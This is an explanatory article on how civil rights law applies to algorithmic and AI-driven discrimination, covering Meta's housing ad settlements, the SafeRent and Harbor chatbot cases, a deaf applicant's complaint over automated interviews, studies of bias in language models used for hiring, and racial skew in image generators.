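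Another Facebook tool, Special Ad Audience, had similar problems. An advertiser uploaded a list of customers, and Facebook found other people like them without using age or sex directly. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the resulting audiences were nearly as skewed as those from the tool that Special Ad Audience replaced, because other data served as proxies for age and sex.

### The government's settlement and the new delivery system

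HUD had opened its own case, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department announces settlement with Meta, formerly Facebook* (2022) traces to an administrative complaint that a HUD official filed in 2018. HUD formally charged Facebook over both ad targeting and ad delivery nine days after the advocates' settlement. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022.

Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a new delivery system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed and about as much as Meta took in every half minute in 2022. The Washington Times (2022) quoted a Justice Department official who said Meta had never before agreed to modify its delivery algorithms because of a civil rights suit.

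Meta calls the new delivery system the Variance Reduction System. According to Meta's own technical account, it works roughly as follows:

1. A landlord buys an ad and chooses its audience. Everyone who fits those choices belongs to the eligible audience.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta compares the actual audience with the eligible one by sex and by estimated race. It estimates race from surnames and neighborhoods, and adds random noise to protect users' privacy.
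3. If a group is seeing too few of the ads, the system adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions to bring the two audiences closer together. It works from group totals and other data about users, so it does not look up an individual's race.
4. It repeats the comparison while the ad runs.

The variance is roughly the share of impressions, or ad views, that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. If 30% of the eligible audience is Black but Black users get only 18% of the impressions, the variance is 12%. In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed that by the end of that year, the variance had to be 10% or less for 81% of covered housing ads by race and 91.7% by sex.

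These targets are fairly loose. If the system raised Black users' impressions from 1,800 to 2,000, the ad would meet the 10% limit. But relative to their share of the eligible audience, Black users would still see the ad about 0.58 times as often as everyone else, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule used in employment.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024, but includes no statement on whether Meta met every target. In a 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying ads and found that it reduced the variance. It also made each person more expensive to reach, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

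They also criticized the settlement's terms. The targets count impressions, so showing an ad twice to one woman counts as much as showing it to two women. Meta could also meet the targets by applying the system only to small advertisers, or by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group. If an ad reaches 600 white and 400 Black users from groups of equal size, cutting the white audience to 400 removes the disparity without helping any Black user.

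Court oversight was to last through June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Unless the court extended that date, Meta no longer has to keep the system. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads, but the federal agencies that would have to sue again have abandoned disparate impact claims.

### Complaints over job and college ads

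The settlement required the new delivery system only for housing ads, but Meta said in 2023 that it would extend the system to job and credit ads. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking, an organization of female truck drivers, filed a charge with the EEOC alleging that Meta used sex and age to decide which users saw job ads. The EEOC has not announced a result, and it generally has to keep charges confidential unless it sues.

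The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in a local court. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steered ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users, who therefore saw fewer ads for public colleges. Imana and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a 2024 experiment. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as the first over Meta's education ads and one of the few to concern only ad delivery.

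Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case in the D.C. Superior Court's July 24, 2025 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She reasoned that the center did not need an injury of its own because the District's consumer law lets a public interest organization sue on behalf of consumers if it has a sufficient connection to their interests. The center could use that law to enforce the District's ban on discrimination by businesses open to the public, and the ban also covers online services. Williams also rejected Meta's defense under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content.

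In a second claim, the center alleges that Meta told users it chose ads for their relevance while choosing them partly by race. This claim does not depend on proving discrimination under the ban. The consumer law also requires no proof that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

The ruling, the latest reported step, settled only whether the case could continue. Meta objected that the complaint did not say how many Black users in the District had received these ads or whether any were worse off. Williams considered the omission irrelevant to standing, but the center may need such figures at trial.

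### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman in Massachusetts, had a federal housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group rejected her application for an apartment it managed because her SafeRent score was too low. When she offered references from a landlord and an employer, the company replied that it "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." She ended up in a neighborhood with more crime, paying $200 more a month.

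SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, scored renters from 200 to 800 using credit history, eviction records and other data. Each landlord chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores. The model counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored housing vouchers, even though a public agency pays the voucher's share of the rent directly to the landlord. Louis's lawyers pointed out that the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers.

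Louis sued in May 2022 with Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, and the Somerville agency. SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not cover it because landlords made the decisions. The federal government filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs on this point. In July 2023, Judge Kelley ruled that the Act forbids certain actions without limiting who can commit them. She wrote that, on the facts alleged, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone determined how the scores worked. She dismissed a state consumer protection claim but let the housing claims continue.

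The Second Circuit's 2026 decision partly supports her. The judges agreed that the Act does not exclude screening companies as a class, but they sided with the trial court in finding that CoreLogic, which applied the landlord's criteria, had not caused the denial. They also reversed Arroyo's earlier win under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The case for causation is stronger when the landlord cannot inspect or adjust a score, but the plaintiffs would still have had to prove that landlords followed it.

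SafeRent settled in March 2024, and Judge Kelley gave final approval that November. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* quotes its explanation that "litigation is time-consuming and expensive." It agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which $1.1 million went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The remaining $1.175 million covered administrative costs, $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, and payments to other voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords had rejected because of their scores.

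The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also restricts what SafeRent can send to landlords:

| What the landlord requests | What SafeRent may provide |
| --- | --- |
| Its "affordable" model | Background information, but no SafeRent score or recommendation |
| Its "market" or "no-credit" model, after certifying that the applicant has no voucher | A score and a recommendation |
| The same models without that certification | Background information only |
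| A tenant score that the National Fair Housing Alliance or another agreed body has found valid for voucher holders | That score |
| An ordinary credit score from another company, such as FICO | That score, if SafeRent names its source |

The agreement does not confine these limits to any state, although *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes them as protecting voucher holders in Massachusetts. The limits last five years from the date SafeRent certified the changes. They had to begin within a year of signing, so they will expire by about March 2030.

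The last row of the table shows a serious gap. A landlord can still reject a voucher holder over her FICO score, which also ignores the voucher and has the racial disparities that Louis's lawyers complained about. But the landlord now has to make that choice without a recommendation from software that claims to predict how good a tenant she will be.

### What the settlements changed

The best-documented change is Facebook's removal of targeting options, because anyone who buys a housing ad can check it. Independent evidence also shows that Meta's new delivery system reduced skew, though at a cost to advertisers. SafeRent has so far made a binding promise to change, but no published figures show whether landlords now accept more voucher holders, the result Louis wanted.

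The payments were too small to deter much. Lawyers received 48% of the maximum SafeRent payment, which looks high, but the class also won limits on scoring, and no one has estimated their monetary value.

Critics object that a settlement sets no precedent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) also bars anyone from using the SafeRent agreement as evidence of wrongdoing. The objection is stronger against the Meta settlement, because the government's case ended before a judge had examined the legal theory. In the SafeRent case, Kelley ruled in 2023, before the settlement, so other plaintiffs can cite that ruling, although it does not bind other judges.

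The settlements also expire, and they bind only the companies that signed them. A rival screening company can keep scoring voucher holders, which is one reason advocates also propose legislation. Other companies do sometimes make similar changes. In 2020 Google, which had been talking to HUD, stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by sex, age or zip code.

Going to trial might not have achieved more. The Connecticut plaintiffs took CoreLogic to trial and in the end won nothing, and other screening companies can now cite the appeals court's decision when renters sue them.

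## Language models that answer or judge applicants

SafeRent and CoreLogic sold software that used records of things like debts and criminal charges. Landlords and employers now also use language models, which learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. A chatbot may answer a person's questions before she applies, and a model may read and score her application. A single discriminatory answer can break the law, while a claim about scores usually requires evidence about many people.

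### A chatbot that refused housing vouchers

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter with a federal housing voucher, tried to rent an apartment in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. A chatbot on the website of the property manager, Harbor Group, told her that the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to a local fair housing group, which investigated the chatbot's replies at over 100 Harbor properties, according to Open Communities (2024). WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports that the investigation lasted more than six months and found over 100 automated refusals.

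Richardson and the group sued Harbor and the chatbot's supplier, PERQ, in federal court in September 2023. Open Communities' announcement, *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), called the chatbot "preprogrammed." The chatbot detected that a renter had a voucher and then announced a blanket ban. The policy was easy to prove because the chatbot put it in writing and gave the same answer across several states.

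The link to federal law was harder to prove. In 2022, Illinois made it illegal to reject renters for using vouchers, as Disability Rights Advocates note, but the Fair Housing Act does not list voucher holders as a protected group. The plaintiffs therefore argued that the ban on vouchers had a disparate impact by race, since Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. In the complaint, quoted in The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial income based housing discrimination* (2023), they also alleged that the companies had "intentionally employed" the chatbot to communicate the ban.

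Those percentages describe who holds vouchers but don't compare the ban's effect on Black renters with its effect on others. Suppose an area has 100,000 renters, of whom 20,000 are Black, and 5,000 renters have vouchers. If 78% of the voucher holders are Black, the ban excludes 3,900 Black renters (19.5%) and 1,100 others (1.4%). Black renters are about 14 times as likely to be excluded. But 80.5% of Black renters and 98.6% of the others remain eligible, a ratio of 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths rule used in employment.

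The plaintiffs also faced an unfavorable precedent. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Illinois, held that refusing vouchers could not support a disparate impact claim because landlords joined the program voluntarily. Illinois has since removed that choice, which weakens the reasoning. The companies settled after four months, so no judge decided the question.

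Judge Sara Ellis signed the consent decree on January 23, 2024, as Law360's *Harbor Group International* records. Evanston Now quotes its main terms:

| Company | What it agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Harbor | Not deny housing to voucher applicants solely because of their source of income |
| Harbor | Report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years |
| PERQ | Not supply any client with a chatbot that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders |
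| Both | Work with Open Communities on what the chatbot should tell renters about vouchers |

The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the parties kept any payment confidential. PERQ's promise probably has the widest effect, because it covers landlords nobody had sued. Harbor's reporting duty covered only states that already protected voucher holders under their own laws, and it has now expired.

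Fair housing groups made a similar allegation against Tenant Turner, whose software schedules apartment viewings. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Tenant Turner Complaint* (2024), more than 440 listings on its site excluded voucher holders on a single day in 2022. The software allegedly blocked voucher holders from booking viewings if the landlord had ruled them out, even where local law forbade this. As in the Harbor case, testers looked for a fixed rule.

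### When the chatbot's replies vary

Many newer leasing chatbots combine fixed rules with generated text, according to *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Two renters who ask similar questions may get different answers because their wording differs. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. How much this complicates a case depends on which rule of the Fair Housing Act the renter relies on.

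The Act forbids statements about a rental that indicate a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic. Courts ask how an ordinary reader or listener would understand the words, so the renter does not have to prove what the landlord intended. In *Jancik v. HUD* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding against a landlord who had advertised for a "mature person" and asked callers about their race. If a chatbot tells a mother that a building is meant for people without children, she may be able to prove a violation with the transcript alone.

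The landlord may reply that the chatbot rarely produces such an answer. That does not excuse the statement, but it does make the problem harder to find. If a chatbot gives an unlawful answer in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in n conversations is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives the unlawful answer in 5% of conversations, a tester who holds 20 conversations has a 64% chance of seeing it, and one who holds 60 has a 95% chance. A landlord who tries the chatbot twice before putting it online has a 90% chance of missing it. If 2,000 renters a year ask the question, about 100 will get the unlawful answer. The landlord has a better defense if the answer appeared only because a tester asked leading questions, since the context affects how an ordinary reader would understand it.

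Steering is harder to prove. It means directing people toward or away from particular homes because of a protected characteristic, so the renter has to show that others got different advice. If testers with the same budget and needs each hold one conversation and the chatbot recommends a different building to each, it might have done so even if their names had been the same. If it recommends one building in 18 of 30 conversations with Black-sounding names and 9 of 30 with white-sounding names, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The testers would still need to show that someone intended the pattern or that it had an unjustified disparate impact.

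A disabled renter who asks for an exception to a rule does not need to compare her treatment with that of other renters. The Act requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations, such as letting a blind renter keep a guide dog in a building that bans pets. If she asks the chatbot, and it answers that no animals are allowed and never passes her request to a person, that answer may amount to a refusal by the landlord. Her claim would be weaker if an employee corrected the answer the same afternoon.

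Chatbots also make testing easier. Spencer Fane points out that testers used to depend on their memory of a conversation with a leasing agent, but now anyone who can open the website can repeat a conversation and keep the transcript. A chatbot that answers everyone could also remove discrimination in who gets a reply. The Habitat Group describes an experiment in which a bot posed as a renter and contacted 8,476 property managers. The managers answered 60% of inquiries sent under white-sounding names, compared with 57.2% for Hispanic-sounding names and 54.4% for Black-sounding names.

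### A deaf applicant's automated interview

Automated interviews can combine both uses, because the software asks the questions and may also judge the answers. In March 2025, the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, Public Justice and another partner filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's Civil Rights Division (Public Justice, 2025). The complaint was against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video interviews.

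The ACLU represents D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. According to its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit since 2019, earned a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, which required a HireVue interview. She had already warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants.

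D.K. asked Intuit for captions written by a person. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes. The assessment took about three hours. Intuit rejected her in August 2024, and an email the next month advised her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening."

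D.K.'s complaint makes two main arguments, which need different evidence. One is that Intuit failed to accommodate her disability. To prove this, she has to show that she needed better captions and did not get an effective substitute, but not that an AI judged her. Employers can choose among effective accommodations, so this argument depends largely on how well she could follow the questions with her browser's captions.

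The other argument is that HireVue's software is likely to score deaf and non-white applicants lower. According to the ACLU, one system turns speech into text, another interprets the text, and a third scores it. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If the transcript is that poor, the later steps cannot assess what the applicant said. D.K. also alleges that Intuit's software had earlier misheard her on customer calls and reported that she was departing from her script.

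HireVue's chief executive denied this, telling HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." An Intuit spokesperson told the same publication that the allegations were meritless and that the company accommodates all candidates. D.K. believed the feedback email was automated because of its return address and generic wording, but those are weak evidence of how Intuit decided. If HireVue is right, the studies of speech recognition have little to do with her rejection, though the accommodation claim would survive.

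Neither agency has announced a finding, and Public Justice's page about the case, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, reports no settlement or lawsuit. The race claim under Title VII faces another obstacle because, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC decided in September 2025 to close charges that rest only on disparate impact. D.K.'s charge also includes disability claims that don't rest on disparate impact, so that policy would not dispose of the whole charge.

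In October 2026 the ACLU complained to California's Civil Rights Department about another hiring test, Criteria Corporation's Emotify, in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism. The ADA forbids medical examinations before a job offer, so if the department agrees that Emotify is one, an applicant could challenge it without statistics about who passed.

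### Which applicants do language models favor?

Researchers usually test language models by changing only the name or stated identity on an application. Their results conflict, even on which groups the models disadvantage.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions about made-up job applicants, loan applicants and patients from three Anthropic models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each profile came in six versions, with names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers found consistent differences between groups in four of the 34 combinations of model, task and type of prompt they analyzed. All four were in hiring, and profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest in each.

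The highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the group effect was less than a third as large as the random variation between runs. But small differences in scores can coincide with a noticeable gap in decisions. In one of the four combinations, the model advanced 50% of applicants with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77, though this comes from only 24 profiles. The lending and triage tests produced no significant result, but with only 12 profiles each, they could have missed a small bias.

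Morla and colleagues also corrected their own earlier draft, which had mistakenly reported substantial disparities. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs for the same group. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is typically about 2.25 times the gap between two, so this comparison showed a disparity where none existed. An expert witness who reports the gap between the best- and worst-treated of several groups could easily make the same mistake.

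Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found bias in the opposite direction. They asked six small models, which anyone can download, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Job ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings of women. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale from 0, where neither of two sets of ratings tends to be higher, to 1, where the sets do not overlap. Ads with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of non-white candidates, with effect sizes from 0.65 to 0.76.

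These effects are much larger, but the test was less like ordinary hiring. The prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright, which real résumés seldom do, and a follow-up experiment indicated that this label was the main cause of the bias. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, so part of the effect may come from the type of job.

Earlier studies, several of which these two papers review, add to the disagreement:

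| Study | What the researchers tested | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Models that match résumés to jobs | White-associated names did better in 85% of comparisons; Black men fared worst |
| Haim and colleagues (2024) | Advice from a model, using 42 prompt templates | Names associated with Black women got the least favorable advice |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Scores for about 361,000 résumés with randomized identities | Black men scored lower and Black women scored higher |
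| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Hiring decisions with realistic details about the employer | Models favored Black and female candidates |

The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. A model that matches résumés to jobs by comparing text may reproduce patterns in its training data, while a chatbot trained to avoid prejudice may overcorrect. Instructions to avoid bias are not a dependable solution. Morla and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks found such instructions worked with simple prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic details.

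A model that marks down white men also creates a legal risk, since Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that plaintiffs from a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else. An employer that has tested its model only for bias against women and minorities therefore cannot assume that the model is legally safe.

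### A paired test with repeated runs

Suppose the insurance company asks a language model to score résumés from 0 to 100 and advances everyone who gets at least 70. The rejected applicant's expert wants to know whether a Black-sounding name lowers the chance of advancing. One matched pair is not enough to tell, because the model might score the same résumé 68 on one run and 73 on the next. So the expert submits each résumé several times under each name.

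For each résumé, the expert calculates a difference, d: the share of runs that advance under the white-sounding name minus the share that advance under the Black-sounding name. The test then compares the average difference, d̄, with how much the differences vary between résumés:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of résumés. A value of t above about 2 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The table shows two ways to use 2,000 runs, assuming the applicant advances in 50% of runs under the white-sounding name and 44% under the Black-sounding name.

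| Résumés | Runs per name for each résumé | Average difference | s | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 6 points | 20 points | 1.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 6 points | 36 points | 2.4 |

The expert gets a significant result only by using more résumés. With five runs each, the result for any one résumé is less certain, so s is larger, but using ten times as many résumés more than offsets this. Treating all 2,000 runs as unrelated would give a z of about 2.7 in both designs. This would exaggerate the evidence from the 20 résumés, because running one résumé 50 times shows very little about how the model treats the others.

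The choice of names also matters, because a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a model may react to one unusual name. Morla and colleagues used five names per group and could not fully separate the effect of the names from the effect of the group. The expert should use many names, submit some résumés twice under the same name to measure random variation, and record the exact model version and settings.

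### What is the "practice" when outputs vary?

A Title VII plaintiff has to identify the employment practice that causes a disparity. In the example, the rejection depends on the model, the prompt, the cutoff of 70 and what the recruiter does with the result. Naming only the model is usually too broad, because the same model can produce different results for the same people when the prompt changes, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi found when they changed the job ads. A more precise claim would challenge the insurer's use of a specific model, prompt and cutoff for a specific group of jobs.

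Using a language model to answer or judge applicants can still be a practice even if the model's outputs vary randomly. An employer that rejected applicants by tossing a weighted coin would have a practice, even though no one could predict a single toss. A court could examine how often each group advanced.

An employer cannot avoid disparate impact claims by letting each recruiter write a different prompt, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that plaintiffs can bring such claims against subjective decisions. But in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class, partly because local managers had made the disputed decisions at their own discretion. Rejected applicants will therefore find it easier to sue together if the company gives all its recruiters the same prompt. If they sue the software's developer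 as the employers' agent, they will need to point to something its customers share, such as a built-in scoring prompt.

An expert could rerun applications with only the prompt changed, just as they might change one model in a chain, and a prompt is easy to change. Suppose the expert replaces "seamless cultural fit" in the prompt with a description of the job's duties, and the gap in selection rates falls from 15 points to 6. That would suggest that the original wording contributed to the gap. The new prompt might also qualify as a less discriminatory alternative, and unlike a new model, it would cost almost nothing.

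Such tests need the original prompts, outputs and settings. Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, but it is less clear whether this covers a chatbot conversation that a recruiter never saved. If nobody can recreate the process, the applicant could try to rely on Title VII's exception for inseparable processes.

The insurer may answer that a person made the final decision, as Meta did about its layoffs. That defense helps only if the person exercised independent judgment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations that favored certain races. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. The insurer's records would show whether its recruiters did the same.

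### Why bias in a laboratory does not prove a violation

Experiments with made-up résumés measure how a name or label changes a model's output, but a disparate impact claim depends on what happened to the people who applied. A lower average score harms an applicant only if it affects whether she advances, so a two-point penalty might change many decisions at one employer and none at another that uses a different cutoff.

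Names may also account for only a small part of the disparity. Suppose the insurer's model advances 45% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and names account for 2 points of that 15-point gap. The other 13 come from information such as colleges, previous employers and gaps in work history, so hiding the names would leave most of the disparity in place.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) separates a disparity into such parts. In its example, sex can affect salary directly or through education and employment, while age can create a difference between men and women that sex did not cause. The paper treats business necessity as a choice about which of these paths to allow. For the insurer, experience with insurance claims might justify part of the gap, while a penalty for time spent raising children might not. But the method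 depends on a diagram of what causes what, and the two sides' experts may draw different diagrams.

Laboratory studies are most useful at the start of a case, when the applicant has no access to the insurer's records. A study of the same model doing a similar task could help make her complaint plausible enough to reach discovery. The ACLU used speech recognition research this way in D.K.'s complaint. HireVue's denial shows the weakness of relying on such research, because even a study that proves a system is biased cannot show that the employer used it.

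## Abusive generated content and the limits of civil rights law

Unlike a renter turned away by a chatbot or a job applicant rejected by a model, most people who receive or appear in offensive AI output have not lost a chance at a home or a job. Whether civil rights law helps them depends on the setting, the protected characteristic involved, the injury and the defendant.

| Example | Covered setting | Protected characteristic | Injury the law recognizes | Likely defendant |
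| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public chatbot answers a user with a racial slur | Usually none under federal law | Race | An insult alone is rarely enough | The chatbot's developer |
| Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a coworker or pupil | Work, or a school with federal funding | Sex | Severe harassment that the employer or school fails to address | The employer or school |
| A voice service misunderstands some callers | Depends on the business | Disability; dialect only as a proxy for race | Loss of equal access | The business that uses the service |
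| An image generator draws almost only white lawyers | None, unless someone uses the images in a setting such as housing ads | Race | None for the general public | The advertiser |

### A racist answer to a member of the public

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a racial slur. Title II of the Civil Rights Act covers public accommodations, but the ones it lists are physical places such as hotels and restaurants. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued AOL for failing to stop anti-Muslim insults in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia held that a chat room is not a place of public accommodation under Title II.

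Section 1981 doesn't require a physical place. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, so it could help a Black customer if a store's chatbot refused to sell to him. A slur alone usually isn't enough to support a claim. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), a gas station clerk shouted racist insults at a Hispanic customer who had just paid. The Fifth Circuit rejected her claim because she had completed her purchase.

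A Section 1981 plaintiff must also prove intent and, under *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), that the outcome would have been different but for race. A paired test that changes only the customer's name can help prove causation, but it does not show that anyone at the company intended the difference.

Some state laws cover more businesses. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever," including online ones. It generally requires intentional discrimination too, and the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) shows what can meet that requirement. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who wanted life insurance, did not see one insurer's Facebook ad because it went only to people aged 25 to 45, and she missed others because they went only to men.

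The trial court dismissed her case, calling Facebook's tools neutral, but the appeals court reversed. According to the complaint, Facebook made advertisers choose ages and genders, and its own algorithms used age and gender to decide who saw each ad. The appeals court reasoned that a tool that explicitly uses sex and age is not neutral, and that a profit motive does not excuse discrimination.

*Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling for treating the publication of an ad like a retail sale and points out that insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. The price comparison is not very persuasive, because a woman who is charged a different price has at least seen the offer.

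Liapes complained of being excluded, but the chatbot's user received the service, along with an insult. That difference mattered in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), in which victims of an investment scam alleged that fraudulent Facebook ads had targeted them by race or national origin. Federal judge Richard Seeborg rejected their Unruh Act claim because targeting people is not excluding them, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog. Advertisers have also escaped liability under *Liapes*. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (2025), a California appeals court found no sign that the university had helped Facebook's algorithm discriminate, according to *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

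A user has a stronger civil rights claim if a company instructs its chatbot to give people of one race worse service. An unexpected slur that nobody at the company wanted is unlikely to support one.

### Sexual deepfakes at work and school

Suppose an employee at the insurance company uses an app to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a nude image and sends it to their team. Title VII treats sexual harassment as sex discrimination if it is severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile work environment. The colleague must show that a reasonable person would find her workplace abusive. Repeated sharing and jokes about the image would strengthen her case.

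It may not matter that the employee made the image at home. In *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024), a prison psychologist complained about sexual posts a colleague made about her on his personal Instagram page. The Ninth Circuit held that online conduct outside the workplace can contribute to a hostile work environment.

The colleague would sue her employer, which is liable for a coworker's harassment if it knew or should have known about it and failed to respond properly. If the company fires the harasser the next morning and removes the image from its systems, she may have no Title VII claim, even if the image remains online. The app's developer is not her employer, so she would need another law to sue the developer.

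Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 protects pupils by forbidding sex discrimination in federally funded education. Its standard for harassment claims is harder to meet than the workplace standard. Under *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a school is liable only if it actually knows of the harassment and responds with deliberate indifference. The harassment must also be so "severe, pervasive, and objectively offensive" that it deprives the pupil of equal access to education, and the school must have substantial control over the harasser and the setting. Images that classmates make and exchange at home may fall outside that control, but a school is easier to sue if it ignores pupils sharing them in class.

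Even a pupil who wins a Title IX suit over a deepfake may recover little, because the victim's main injury is often emotional distress. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under two disability provisions tied to federal funding, and many lower courts have applied the ruling to Title IX.

### A service that works worse for some people

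Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a voice assistant that cannot understand a customer with a deaf accent. The ADA covers banks and requires them to communicate effectively with disabled customers. The customer does not have to prove that the bank meant to exclude her. The bank would normally have to offer another way to communicate, such as text or a human operator, unless that would be an undue burden.

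Courts disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses without physical premises. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a blind man sue over a website and app because they connected customers to Domino's restaurants. A California appeals court held in *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022) that the ADA does not cover a shop with only a website. California's Unruh Act makes every ADA violation a violation of state law, without the proof of intent it otherwise requires, and allows damages of at least $4,000. An online-only company in California can therefore be liable for deliberately excluding blind customers but may escape liability for an app they cannot use.

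A Black customer whom the assistant misunderstands because of her dialect has a weaker legal claim. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. No federal statute lists dialect as a protected characteristic. She could argue that dialect is a proxy for race, but without proof of intent she needs a disparate impact claim, which neither Section 1981 nor the Unruh Act allows.

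The same recognition error could support a Title VII claim if it happened in an automated job interview. Some local laws, including the District of Columbia's, also cover unjustified effects on customers. Elsewhere, two customers may have equal trouble reaching the bank, but only the disabled one has a right to an alternative.

### Racial disparities in image generators

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested three image generators. They asked for people with particular occupations, surnames or home towns, using 50 prompts of each kind and generating 100 images per prompt from each model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the apparent race of each person. The researchers compared the results with census figures using the total variation distance:

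distance = ½ × sum over racial groups of |share of images − share in the census|

A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. This is essentially the measure called variance in Meta's settlement. If a model picked people at random from the census population, samples of 100 images would have an average distance of at most about 0.08.

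| Model | Average distance | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flux Schnell | 0.31 | Overrepresented white people; faces classified as Black resembled one another more than those of other groups |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.31 | Overrepresented white people; produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.45 | Underrepresented white and Hispanic people; produced the widest range of skin tones |

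All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen did so most severely, with only 172 of about 15,000 images classified as Black. It did not match the census share for any prompt where that share was above 5%. Imagen and Flux have the same average distance despite quite different results, so a single score can miss large differences between models.

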